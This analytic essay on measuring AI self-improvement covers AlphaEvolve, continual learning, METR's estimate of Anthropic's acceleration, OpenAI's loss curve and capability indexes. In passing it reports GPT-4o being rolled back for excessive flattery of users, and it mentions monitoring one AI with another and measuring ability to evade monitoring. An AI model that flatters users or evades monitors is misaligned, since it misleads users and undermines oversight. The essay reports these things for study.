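When a model becomes cheaper to run, a company can run more copies of it on the same budget without changing the model. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year, about 1.5-fold from better hardware and threefold from better algorithms. Anthropic ran 30,000 research agents in August 2026. If costs fell fourfold, the same budget would run 120,000 equally capable agents a year later, or 90,000 if the company kept its old chips. But a company might spend much of the saving on larger models or longer reasoning instead.

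AI now produces some of these savings. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced an agent that runs on the company's Gemini models. The agent puts promising programs from a database into a prompt, Gemini proposes changes to them, and automatic tests score the results. The best programs go back into the database for another round.

AlphaEvolve has saved small percentages of Google's very large computing budget. It made one of the low-level programs used in training Gemini 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. The program must therefore have taken up only about a twentieth of the training time, another case of Amdahl's law. On a 90-day run, the saving would be less than a day. AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines, which continuously recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources.

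Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes the agent as a core part of the company's infrastructure. Google regularly uses it to design its next AI chips. In two days, the agent also found better rules for managing cache memory, a job that previously took people months.

These gains all come from AI improving AI, but they reach AlphaEvolve itself at very different times. A faster program for running Gemini helps as soon as engineers install it. A better chip may take years to arrive, but it doesn't have to wait for a new model. Faster training helps only from the next Gemini onwards.

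### Continual learning and the problem of forgetting

Continual learning could remove the boundary between training and use. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, built a small-scale version called SEAL, in which a model writes its own training material. The model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", such as a list of facts that follow from it. The software then trains the model on that text:

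θ′ = SFT(θ, SE)

θ and θ′ are the old and new weights, SE is the self-edit, and SFT is ordinary training on examples. The updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it again. Self-edits that lead to better answers become training examples, so the model gets better at writing its own training material.

The main test used a model with 7 billion weights, tiny by frontier standards. It answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before any training, and training on the passages raised this only to 33.5%. With self-edits it reached 39.7%, and after two rounds of practice at writing them it reached 47.0%. With notes from GPT-4.1, a much larger model, it reached 46.3%. Each self-edit took 30 to 45 seconds to try out, so two rounds of 50 passages, with five self-edits per passage, would take four to six hours if the software tried them one at a time.

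The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting. A network stores many skills in the same weights, so teaching it a new skill can damage the ones it already has. When SEAL learned a series of passages, its answers about the earlier ones gradually got worse, although its performance did not collapse.

A loss too small to notice in one update can be serious over a year. If each nightly update erased 0.5% of a skill, only about 16% of it would be left after 365 nights. At 0.01% a night, 96% would be left.

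*STABLE* (2025) adds a gate to SEAL that checks each proposed update for signs of forgetting, then rejects the harmful ones or scales them down. Engineers can also mix old material into the new training data. Both methods take extra computing time, and a strict gate could also block useful learning.

Further training can also make a model worse. A model might try two approaches, see why they fail, and succeed with a third. If engineers then train it only on the successful attempt, it doesn't learn why the others failed. Qu's team found that a careless version of self-distillation, in which a model trains on its own output, could damage the model's reasoning.

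By late 2026, researchers could do continual learning with small models and over limited periods, but deployed products did not normally use it. Qu said in September that what agents learn while serving users mostly stays in their context or memory and usually does not return to training automatically. So when an assistant seems to be learning about a user, it is usually adding to its notes. Chen and colleagues similarly find in their survey that weight updates during use typically last for a session, while changes to the scaffold can build up indefinitely.

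### Agent-2 and what its number tracks

The scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, April 2025) imagines continual learning at the frontier through a fictional company, OpenBrain, and its series of AI agents. Agent-1 gets so many updates that "finishes training" is "a bit of a misnomer", and OpenBrain never finishes training Agent-2. From January 2027 it updates Agent-2's weights every day, using data that the previous day's version generated. OpenBrain still numbers its agents, however, and introduces Agent-3 in March.

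The model numbers don't track training compute very well. Training Agent-0 takes 10²⁷ operations, and a comment in the LessWrong discussion of *AI 2027*, apparently by one of the scenario's authors, puts the early version of Agent-2 at 10²⁸. The model number goes up by two while compute increases tenfold, which is only half a generation by the hundredfold rule.

Capability gains don't line up with model generations either. Early in 2026, Agent-1 makes algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast as it would be without AI. A year later, that multiplier is 2 for the latest version of Agent-1, 3 for Agent-2 and 4 for Agent-3. Updates released under the Agent-1 name therefore raise the multiplier by a third, the same proportional gain as the step from Agent-2 to Agent-3.

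OpenBrain probably changes the version number when it changes how it builds the system. Agent-3 can reason and remember in long lists of numbers instead of written words, and OpenBrain has a more efficient way to train it on the results of long reasoning. A model trained daily on new data still counts as the same agent, however much it improves.

The numbers also make the story easier to follow, sometimes by leaving out a complication. Chinese spies steal Agent-2's weights in February 2027. OpenBrain keeps training its own copy, so by March there are two different systems called Agent-2. OpenBrain also uses Agent-2 to monitor Agent-3, and someone would have to decide which day's version of Agent-2 to use.

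Anthropic sketches a similar future, without giving a date, in its June 2026 essay. If agents learn to build and train models themselves, "future versions of Claude could be continuously improved by Claude itself". This sentence combines separate versions with continuous improvement, while elsewhere the essay defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor. Continuous improvement and building a successor would both count as Claude improving Claude, because "Claude" is a product name that has already been used for many sets of weights. An evaluator could compare a successor with the model before it, but could compare a continuously changing Claude with its earlier states only if Anthropic saved copies along the way.

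### A year of daily updates

Suppose a company updates one model every night for a year, and the model gains 0.06 points a day on a capabilities index. Nobody could tell Tuesday's model from Monday's. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for GPT-5.2 was eight points wide, and this model would need more than four months to gain that much. But by the end of the year it would have gained 22 points, which is the gap between GPT-4o and o3 on the AECI.

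How many generations is that? Each of the five meanings gives a different answer.

| Meaning | New generations in the year | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | The company never starts a fresh pretraining run |
| Version name | 0 to 365 | The company can rename the model as often as it likes |
| Training compute | 0.07 | If each update uses 0.1% of the original compute, the total rises by 36.5% |
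| Capability | 1 | The model gains 22 points, if a generation means 20 |
| Descent | 365 | Each day's model does much of the work on the next |

The base-model count is still accurate, but it misses everything that happened. The capability count comes closest to describing the year.

Descent gives an absurdly high number because it counts every small update as a new generation. The alternative is to count people as generation zero and place each model one generation above the average of its contributors, weighted by their share of the work. If each day's model does a share *a* of the work on the next and people do the rest, the generation number settles at 1/(1 − *a*), which is 2 if AI does half of the work and 10 if it does 90%. The number keeps rising by one a day only if AI does all of the work. This version of descent is useful as a measure of how much of the work people still do, but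 it no longer counts generations.

Researchers also lack a good way to record this kind of development. Chen and colleagues classify papers by what the system improves. A single system that improves its answers, then its evaluator, then its research methods would fall into three categories, and nothing in the classification would show that it was the same system. Chen and colleagues know of no existing measurement that would show this.

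### A hundred specialists

Now suppose the company makes a hundred copies of one model and trains each for a different job, such as cleaning data, writing chip code or designing tests. Every week, the specialists exchange what they have learned. Scaffold changes are easy to pass on. Training data is also easy to send, but each recipient has to train on it. Weight changes are harder to share and usually work only in models built on the same base model.

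A better scaffold would help some models more than others. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best scaffold added 40.5 points to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score but only 10 to o3-mini's.

After the first full exchange, every specialist has contributions from all the others. If a model counts as one generation later than its latest contributor, all hundred specialists move up together every week, including any that received only a trivial fix, so the generation number just counts weeks. If generations are defined by base model, all hundred stay in one generation until the company gives some of them a new base, and then the group spans two.

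Testing the specialists one at a time would miss most of their progress. Suppose each of the hundred specialists solves 90% of the tasks in its own field and 60% in the other 99. Each one averages about 60% over all the fields, but if a router sends every task to the right specialist, the group solves 90%. Counting compute separately for each specialist also understates progress. If training each one takes 1% of the compute used for the original model, each is 0.002 generations ahead of it. Training all hundred doubles the total compute, which is 0.15 generations.

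The group is therefore a better unit than the model for self-improvement too. As with Burtsev's network of laboratories, a group of specialists can be above the threshold even if each one alone is far below it. Suppose there are 100 specialists, and an improvement to one leads to a further improvement 0.2 times as large in the same specialist and 0.01 times as large in each of the other 99. The group's reproduction number is then 0.2 + 99 × 0.01, or 1.19. Someone who tested a single specialist in isolation would find only 0.2 and conclude that acceleration was impossible.

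Version names still work here, because a company can give one name to the whole group, much as OpenAI did with GPT-5.

### Why developers will keep fixed versions

Developers have good practical reasons to keep saving and releasing fixed versions. Testing a model for dangerous abilities can take weeks. If the model changed every night, a two-week test would end with results for a version that was 14 updates out of date. Most of those updates would be harmless, but small ones can matter. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, found that the new version flattered users excessively, and within days went back to an earlier version, which it could do only because it had saved one. Regulators also need a stable version to examine.

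Customers build software around a particular model's behavior, and an update that improves the average answer can still break a program that relies on answers in a certain format. For this reason, OpenAI has for years offered dated versions of its models alongside names that always point to the latest version.

Experiments need fixed versions too. Zhang and colleagues could attribute their gains to the scaffold only because the model stayed the same. Comparing one Claude with the next on Anthropic's speed-up test requires knowing which model produced each result. Self-improving systems also depend on saved versions. The Darwin Gödel Machine did better with an archive of old agents than without one, and a gate like the one in *STABLE* has to compare the model before and after an update.

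These are strong reasons to expect fixed versions to survive, at least for released models. But a fixed version doesn't have to be a generation. If the company in the first thought experiment released its model every quarter, customers would see four jumps of about 5.5 points. If it released the model every month, they would see twelve jumps of about 1.8 points. The model would improve at the same steady rate either way, and the company's own researchers could be using a version from the night before.

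Freezing a model's weights doesn't freeze the whole system. An agent that keeps adding to its memory and rewriting its tools can behave quite differently after six months, even with the same weights. A customer who needs the agent to stay the same has to freeze its memory and tools too, and give up whatever it would have learned.

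## Steps or a steady slope in the record of 2025 and 2026

In 2026 Anthropic's models rose well above the trend they had followed until late 2025, and OpenAI's base models began to improve several times faster than before. This could be a jump, in which one model lands above the trend and its successors improve from there at the old pace, or a change of slope, in which every later model improves faster. If the record consists mostly of jumps, counting models is still useful for forecasting, because particular models brought the gains. If the slope has changed, the gain per year is more useful.

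### Why a few models can fit both patterns

Suppose a company's best models gain 15 points a year on a capabilities index until some date, and the company releases three more models two, four and six months after that date. If scores jump 5 points on that date and then rise at the old pace, all three models score 5 points above the old trend. If the pace instead doubles to 30 points a year, they score 2.5, 5 and 7.5 points above it. The two patterns differ by at most 2.5 points for any of these models, while Epoch AI's uncertainty range for GPT-5.2 was eight points wide.

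An analyst who assumes the wrong pattern can also get a convincing result. If the three models really made a single jump of 5 points and the pace never changed, keeping the old trend and fitting a change of slope by least squares would still give a new pace of about 28 points a year, 1.9 times the old one.

Whether the break was a jump or a change of slope matters much more for forecasts than for describing the past. Two years after the break, a jump would still leave the company 5 points above its old trend, while a change of slope would put it 30 points above. That 25-point difference is larger than the gap between GPT-4o and o3 on the AECI, Anthropic's internal index.

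The pace could also keep rising. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. The most recent models provide the best evidence of which pattern is right, because the patterns differ more over time, but companies usually have not released those models.

### The jump at Claude Mythos Preview

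Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It scored 5.8 points above the trend of the company's earlier frontier models on the AECI. That trend rose by about 13.6 points a year, so Mythos Preview was roughly five months ahead of it. Claude Opus 4.7 followed nine days later and scored only 1.0 point above the trend, which is within the margin of error. On this evidence alone, Mythos Preview looks like a jump confined to one new class of model, and the Opus line still seems to be improving at about its old pace.

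Anthropic also calculated how much the slope had changed, and the answer depended heavily on where it placed the break. With the break at Opus 4.5, from November 2025, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.9 times the old pace. With the break at Opus 4.6, from February 2026, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, or 4.3 times. The later break leaves Mythos Preview as almost the only evidence for the new pace, and any single model well above the trend would produce a steep line there. Opus 4.7 would have lowered the estimate, but it scored below Mythos Preview and the calculation used only models that set a new record. Counting only record-setting models is a reasonable way to track a company's best model, but here it excludes the result that most favours a jump.

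Anthropic said that the gains it could identify were "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance". It had interviewed the people involved, who confirmed they made the advances without significant help from the weaker models available at the time. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence but the hardest to substantiate publicly, because the details would reveal sensitive research. It gave outside reviewers more detail.

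The timing makes the statement plausible, though the public can't check it. Mythos Preview could not have helped with its own pretraining. dprkay also expects a fairly long delay between a model becoming available and its help showing up in later scores, because training and learning to use the model well both take time. Opus 4.7 is therefore weak evidence on whether Mythos Preview was speeding up research. Any such effect should have appeared from the summer onwards.

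### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's assessment of Anthropic from 5 November 2026, which covers that later period. A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff was at the company from 12 August to 29 October. It interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment except free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis.

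METR estimates that AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that pace, Anthropic makes about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. METR also saw scores for unreleased models. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR placed these models on the same timeline as the public ones by using the date when most employees got access to each.

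The unreleased models are the best evidence against a single jump at Mythos with no other change in the pace of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone allowed a case for this view. That case no longer works when the unreleased models are included, and the estimated acceleration rises from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

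Scores that Anthropic published a month later support the same conclusion. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 140.5 in February 2025. Adding 15 points a year and one jump of 5.8 points, the size of Mythos Preview's, gives about 173 in November 2026. Fable 5.2 scored 179.4 that month, and Anthropic's strongest unreleased model scored 186.3. Several such jumps could explain the higher scores, but several in a year would amount to a faster slope.

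The size of the speedup is far less certain. Brinsa points out that the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include in the fit. Other assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. Relatively slow progress at Anthropic before late 2025 may also make the later growth look faster. Most of the METR team settled on "about twice as fast", and METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

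The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons. The index may have understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the figure of 1.9 too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which would make the comparison with those developers misleading. The public evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right. From an old pace of 15 points a year, Anthropic would now be gaining 21 points a year under the lower estimate or about 29 under the higher one.

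All these figures describe well-specified tasks with answers that are easy to check. Anthropic's benchmarks are also close to saturated, and METR had the same difficulty with its own tests of public models. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the capabilities as "getting harder to measure". When most models solve most tasks, a few hard tasks determine the top scores.

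AI may be improving more slowly at ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with OpenAI's and Google's data on the length of real tasks that their AI completes 80% of the time. Estimates based on a model's capability score are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts implied. Real tasks are messier than benchmark tasks, so a large gap between the estimates and the companies' figures is not surprising. The slow growth is harder to reconcile with a doubled pace of progress, but the data cover only four months and a different company from the one METR assessed.

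Anthropic's redactions also make METR's conclusions hard to check, so readers have to take METR's word for much of the case. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could say where a redaction affected its conclusions. Much of the redacted evidence reportedly had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have ended the disagreement. Anthropic's reason for the redactions is that the details could help other developers go faster, which is credible if they explain how Anthropic itself went faster.

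### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic is now moving at twice its old pace, AI would account for 0.8 of the extra 1.0, and the company would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, which fits Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

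Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much AI had contributed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, staff said on average that the most capable internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

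Turning a gain in individual speed into a faster overall pace requires an assumption about how much progress depends on researchers' work, and the published assumptions differ enormously. In April, Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall pace would take a productivity gain roughly ten times the fourfold one its staff had reported, so about fortyfold. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to

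*L*^0.55 · *C*^0.45

where *L* is research labour, from people or AI, and *C* is the compute available for research. With compute fixed, a gain of only 3.5 times in labour is enough to double the pace. If the twelvefold figure were right, Greenblatt's formula would give a pace 3.9 times as fast, and Anthropic's April estimate would give about 1.6. METR's guess lies between the two, much nearer to Anthropic's.

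Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses the same formula to argue that METR's 80% is too high. When AI lets researchers test more ideas, Anthropic has a strong incentive to buy more compute to test them. If AI doubles research labour and Anthropic doubles its research compute to match, progress goes twice as fast. AI alone would have made it only 2^0.55, or 1.46, times as fast, so AI's share of the increase is 46%. Tadepalli likewise puts the share below half, and says the result does not depend on this formula.

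METR's finding on training compute doesn't fully answer this, because a company can spend much more on experiments without making its final training runs grow any faster. But Tadepalli infers the extra spending from Anthropic's incentives, and how much of the increase to credit to AI depends partly on definition. If Anthropic bought the chips because AI had made them worth buying, one could credit AI with the whole increase. Forecasters mainly need to know that better agents and more chips go together, so if chips run short, better agents will bring much less acceleration than they have so far.

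The attribution also matters for Anthropic's own policy, which commits the company to treating progress as "dramatically accelerated" when it is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Brinsa reports that the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two, though Anthropic thought it more likely too high than too low, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, concludes that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. A range of 1.1 to 2.9 is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

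### A late doubling, or a jump and a smaller bend

nostalgebraist's rival explanation, that reasoning training doubled Anthropic's pace a year after it doubled OpenAI's, starts from an earlier acceleration. Epoch AI found that the best score on its own index, the ECI, began to grow 90% faster in April 2024. Growth in METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, sped up by 40% that October. nostalgebraist traces the change in the ECI to OpenAI alone.

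The frontier isn't moving about four times as fast as it did at first, as it would be if agents had doubled the pace again in 2025. Anthropic started at a slightly higher pace than OpenAI, so its own single doubling was enough to make it faster and let it catch up.

A weakness of nostalgebraist's explanation is that it requires Anthropic to have scaled up reasoning training only towards the end of 2025, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet could already reason at length in February. That is possible, and METR also thinks that factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025. The disagreement is over 2026, when METR thinks AI's help became the main cause of the fast pace, but reasoning training could have kept the pace high without that help.

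dprkay combines the two patterns. After redrawing METR's chart in several ways, dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one matches the data quite well. Starting the new slope ten weeks after the early version of Mythos Preview, to give researchers time to use it, raises the figure to 1.69. METR's evidence counts against a jump with no change of slope, but it does not exclude this mixture.

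Without the Mythos models, dprkay's line for the recent Claude models rises by 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos line, so the smaller Opus models are catching up. Anthropic may be training them on the output of the larger models, a technique called distillation, but dprkay thinks this is only part of the explanation because Opus 5.5 is already close to the Mythos line. If distillation is contributing, some of the fast growth in Opus is temporary.

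dprkay's best guess is that Anthropic spent much of 2026 at about 1.5 times its old pace and reached twice that pace only recently. The chart's error bars are wide enough that dprkay also considers it possible that the whole pattern is noise that happens to match what people expected. There is a subtler worry too. Developers train for popular benchmarks, and researchers write new benchmarks to suit the current models, so an index built from benchmarks may tend to produce straight lines whatever the models are doing.

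### The bend in OpenAI's loss curve

OpenAI's pretraining loss shows a much sharper change than any capabilities index. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the loss, and the lines meet at February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that point and by about 0.156 a year after it, or 7.1 times as fast. If the loss uses natural logarithms, the typical probability a model gives the correct next token rose by about 2% a year before the break and by about 17% a year after it.

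The fit excludes OpenAI's unreleased November model, so that model is a useful check on it. Its loss is 0.029 lower than GPT-6.2's. This improvement would have taken about sixteen months at the old pace and a little over two at the new one. gw estimates that GPT-6.2 came five to six months after the March base model that OpenAI called Spud, so the real interval was probably two or three months. The steep line has therefore held for at least one more model. It can't hold for very long, because loss would reach zero in less than five years, and no model can predict code perfectly.

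gw thinks OpenAI's two-year backlog of pretraining research explains the bend and says METR should have included this possibility in its analysis. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months, so the five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 left room for a few successively larger runs, some of them overlapping. gw offers this as the null hypothesis, the explanation that others should have to beat, and does not insist that it is true.

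This would be a jump spread over several models. If a backlog goes into one base model in March and then into two or three larger ones, the chart looks exactly like a change of slope until the backlog runs out. The November model is consistent with gw's account, since it could have come from the last of those larger runs.

The bend may also be partly an artefact of measurement, a concern Mowshowitz attributes to the philosopher Toby Ord. Mowshowitz doubts it but notes that OpenAI admits its sample of held-out text is small. The sample comes from OpenAI's own code, most of which AI now writes. Newer models may predict such code better because their training data contains more text like it. If so, some of the fall in loss would reflect familiarity with this kind of code.

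The change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o could also matter. If the newer tokenizer raised the loss of every later model, the published figures understate OpenAI's progress before 2026. If the true early pace were twice as high, the acceleration would be about 3.5 times instead of 7.1, which is still a large change. The tokenizer can't have caused the February break itself, because every model around the break came after the switch.

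The capabilities indexes are a bigger problem for the loss data. Techkoll reports that neither the ECI nor METR's index, the MCI, breaks trend when OpenAI's loss does. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that, among reasoning models with downloadable weights, ECI scores at a fixed loss rise about half as fast as the best score overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). Roughly half of these models' progress therefore comes from something other than lower loss. If the same were true at OpenAI, and the half that comes from lower loss had sped up sevenfold, the ECI should now be rising about four times as fast as before.

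It isn't, so at least one step in that calculation is wrong for OpenAI. Loss on OpenAI's code may exaggerate the improvement in its base models, a given fall in loss may now bring less capability than it used to, or gains from post-training may have slowed while pretraining improved. Models may also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, a hypothesis METR raises in a note that it says was reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports. Ivanov also warns that the result may not apply to closed models.

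The lack of a break in the trend is good evidence for nostalgebraist's view. OpenAI's use of agents rose steeply in 2026, so if agents can double a laboratory's pace, OpenAI's capability scores should have started to show a second doubling. They haven't, but this could be because the agents' help takes time to affect the scores, especially as OpenAI's agents only began to put in more workdays than its researchers in June.

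### Predictions for the next models

The readings lead to different expectations for the first half of 2027. The figures below extend each pace to June, starting from the two strongest models of November 2026, Anthropic's at 186.3 on the AECI and OpenAI's at a loss of 0.732.

| Reading | What the next models should show |
|---|---|
| One jump at Mythos, then the old pace | AECI of about 195 |
| Lasting change of slope (METR's main fit) | AECI of about 203, or more if AI's help keeps growing |
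| Jump plus a smaller bend (dprkay) | AECI of about 203 or more, with the Opus and Mythos lines converging |
| Late doubling from reasoning training (nostalgebraist) | AECI of about 203, with no second doubling |
| Backlog in pretraining (gw) | Loss near 0.72 if the backlog is already used up, lower if a large run remains |
| The bend in loss continues | Loss of about 0.64 |
| Measurement artefact (Toby Ord) | A much smaller bend when OpenAI measures the same models on different text |

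METR's and nostalgebraist's readings predict the same scores for the next few Claude models, so those scores can't show which reading is right. The two differ over what happens as the agents improve. The pace should rise again if AI's help is the main cause, but stay level or fall if reasoning training is. *METR Time Horizons*, a forecast from early 2026, found that the time horizon was growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicted slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute and could no longer grow faster than the rest. dprkay suspects that this share is already too high to double again.

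Other laboratories offer a quicker test. Reasoning training would not easily explain a second doubling in OpenAI's capability scores, because OpenAI adopted it first. Google's models would be informative for the same reason if the company published dates and scores for its internal models.

The loss data should distinguish gw's reading from the other readings sooner, because the two paces are so far apart. Lorica reports that OpenAI's chief scientist expects AI to contribute to a similar burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027. A second burst so soon would count against gw's reading, because OpenAI would not have had time to accumulate another two-year backlog. A return to the old pace would be weaker evidence for gw's reading if OpenAI had also agreed to limits on pretraining. A low score for Anthropic in June would also be hard to interpret, because its decision to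 delay its next pretraining run could produce one under any of these readings.

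## Measures of progress that do not count generations

OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall about seven times faster in February 2026, while the capabilities indexes stayed on their earlier trends. A forecast for 2027 therefore depends heavily on which measure it extends. The main measures are effective compute, pretraining loss, capabilities indexes, the time horizon and the speed-up factor. None requires deciding where one generation ends and the next begins, but they rest on very different assumptions.

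### Effective compute

Effective compute is *C* × *A*, where *C* is training compute and *A* is algorithmic efficiency relative to a reference year. No company publishes a current value, but it can be roughly estimated. Most Claude models released in 2026 used at most about five times GPT-4's estimated training compute. If algorithms have improved threefold a year since GPT-4's release, as Epoch AI estimates, *A* is about 56, and a model at that limit has about 280 times GPT-4's effective compute. With a twofold annual improvement, the multiple is about 64, and with a fivefold improvement, it is about 1,800. The estimate is uncertain mainly because *A* compounds over almost four years.

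A single value of *A* also assumes that better algorithms save the same proportion of compute whatever the target. In a July note on comparing AI agents, METR (2026) examines a similar assumption about the cost of running a model. The note compares the least expenditure at which each agent reaches a given score. If every new generation cut that expenditure by the same factor at every score, the factor would fully describe the improvement. But METR sees some reason to think that new models typically make the most difference at high expenditure. A new model might halve the cost of an easy task and also finish a hard one that its predecessor could not finish at any price, which makes the saving factor two for the first task and infinite for the second. The saving from better training algorithms also depends on the target, since the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew as the loss target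 got harder.

### Pachocki's case for loss

Pachocki treats a base model as both a predictor and a compressor. A theorem of Claude Shannon's implies that software can store a token in about −log₂ *p* bits if the model gives it probability *p*, so a model with a lower loss can compress a text into a smaller file. Pachocki thinks progress in training better compressors is the key to understanding how AI advances, and wants developers to use loss to compare their models and set shared safety standards.

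Loss also has practical advantages. Nobody has to write new tasks as models improve, and Lorica notes that loss has held up well while many benchmarks became obsolete. It is also unusually predictable. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss with a curve of the form *L* = *aC*^*b* + *c*, where *C* is training compute, *b* is negative and *c* is the loss that no amount of compute can remove (*GPT-4 Technical Report*, 2023).

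overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the figures that Pachocki gives for OpenAI's main evaluation text. The other columns below convert them, assuming natural logarithms, and the table adds OpenAI's strongest unreleased model.

| Model or level | Loss | Bits per token | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 1.43 | 37% |
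| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 1.31 | 40% |
| Model that began producing mathematical breakthroughs | about 0.76 | 1.10 | 47% |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 1.06 | 48% |
| Level at which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 0.98 to 1.01 | 50% to 51% |

The rise from 37% to 47% between the first ChatGPT and a model that makes discoveries in mathematics is larger than it looks, because the gain compounds with every token. Lowering the loss by 0.23 makes a passage of 1,000 tokens about 10¹⁰⁰ times more probable. Most tokens in a program are easy to guess, so much of the improvement probably comes from the few that require understanding what the program does.

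The last row implies that if loss continues to fall by 0.156 a year, as it has since February, OpenAI will reach a loss of 0.70 about two and a half months after the November model and 0.68 about four months after it. At the pace of 2022 to 2025, it would not reach those losses until 2028 and 2029.

The models' capabilities at that level are much less certain. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki also drew the link between 0.76 and mathematics after the fact, from one company's models.

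### Kaplan's reply

In Anthropic's response of 4 December, Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. His main objection is that loss leaves out whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning.

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their index scores are 127 and 149. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, loss fell by 0.028 and the index score rose by 10 points. At that rate, a 22-point gain from pretraining alone would have needed a loss of about 0.84, which OpenAI had still not reached with GPT-5.5, a year after o3. A forecaster who followed only loss would have missed the largest advance of that period.

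Pachocki could accept all of this. He acknowledges in his post that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, does not lower the model's loss, and he proposed limits based on loss together with other measurements. The two scientists differ mostly over how much weight to give loss. According to oaoage, Anthropic wants to combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

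Ivanov gives the best estimate of how much a measure based only on loss misses. He fitted a linear formula to 19 open-weight reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026, with between 8 billion and a trillion weights, to predict a model's score on Epoch AI's index from its base model's loss and its release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the overall rate. Three years at that rate would add about 21 points, nearly the gap between GPT-4o and o3, even if the base model did not improve.

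Kaplan also objects that developers can change the number through the training mix or the format of the test. As Ivanov points out, a model that never wrote the letter Z would have infinite loss on ordinary text, however capable it was otherwise. Comparisons between companies are also limited to slopes for now, because each company tests on its own code.

A common test text would solve part of this problem. It would have to be newer than every model's training data, and the loss would have to be calculated per character or byte, because models divide text into tokens differently. Ivanov did something close to this with nine data sets, grouped into three mixes of web text, code and miscellaneous material. Models ranked similarly on all three, and the choice of mix hardly changed his result. This is mild evidence against the worry that OpenAI's curve mostly reflects a growing emphasis on code,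 though his sample contains no closed models.

### One score from many benchmarks

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* rests on a formula that predicts model *m*'s score on benchmark *b* as

score = σ(α_*b*(*C*_*m* − *D*_*b*))

where *C*_*m* is the model's capability, *D*_*b* is the benchmark's difficulty and α_*b* is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. With α at 1, a model one unit better should score 73%, and a model two units better 88%. Software finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores at once, so two models can be compared even if they have taken mostly different tests. Epoch AI then rescales the results, which is where fixed points such as GPT-5's 150 come from.

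*GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports the highest score for GPT-6 Astra, at 166, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. Epoch AI puts Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, at 162.5, which is 12.5 points above GPT-5 after ten months, or about 15 points a year.

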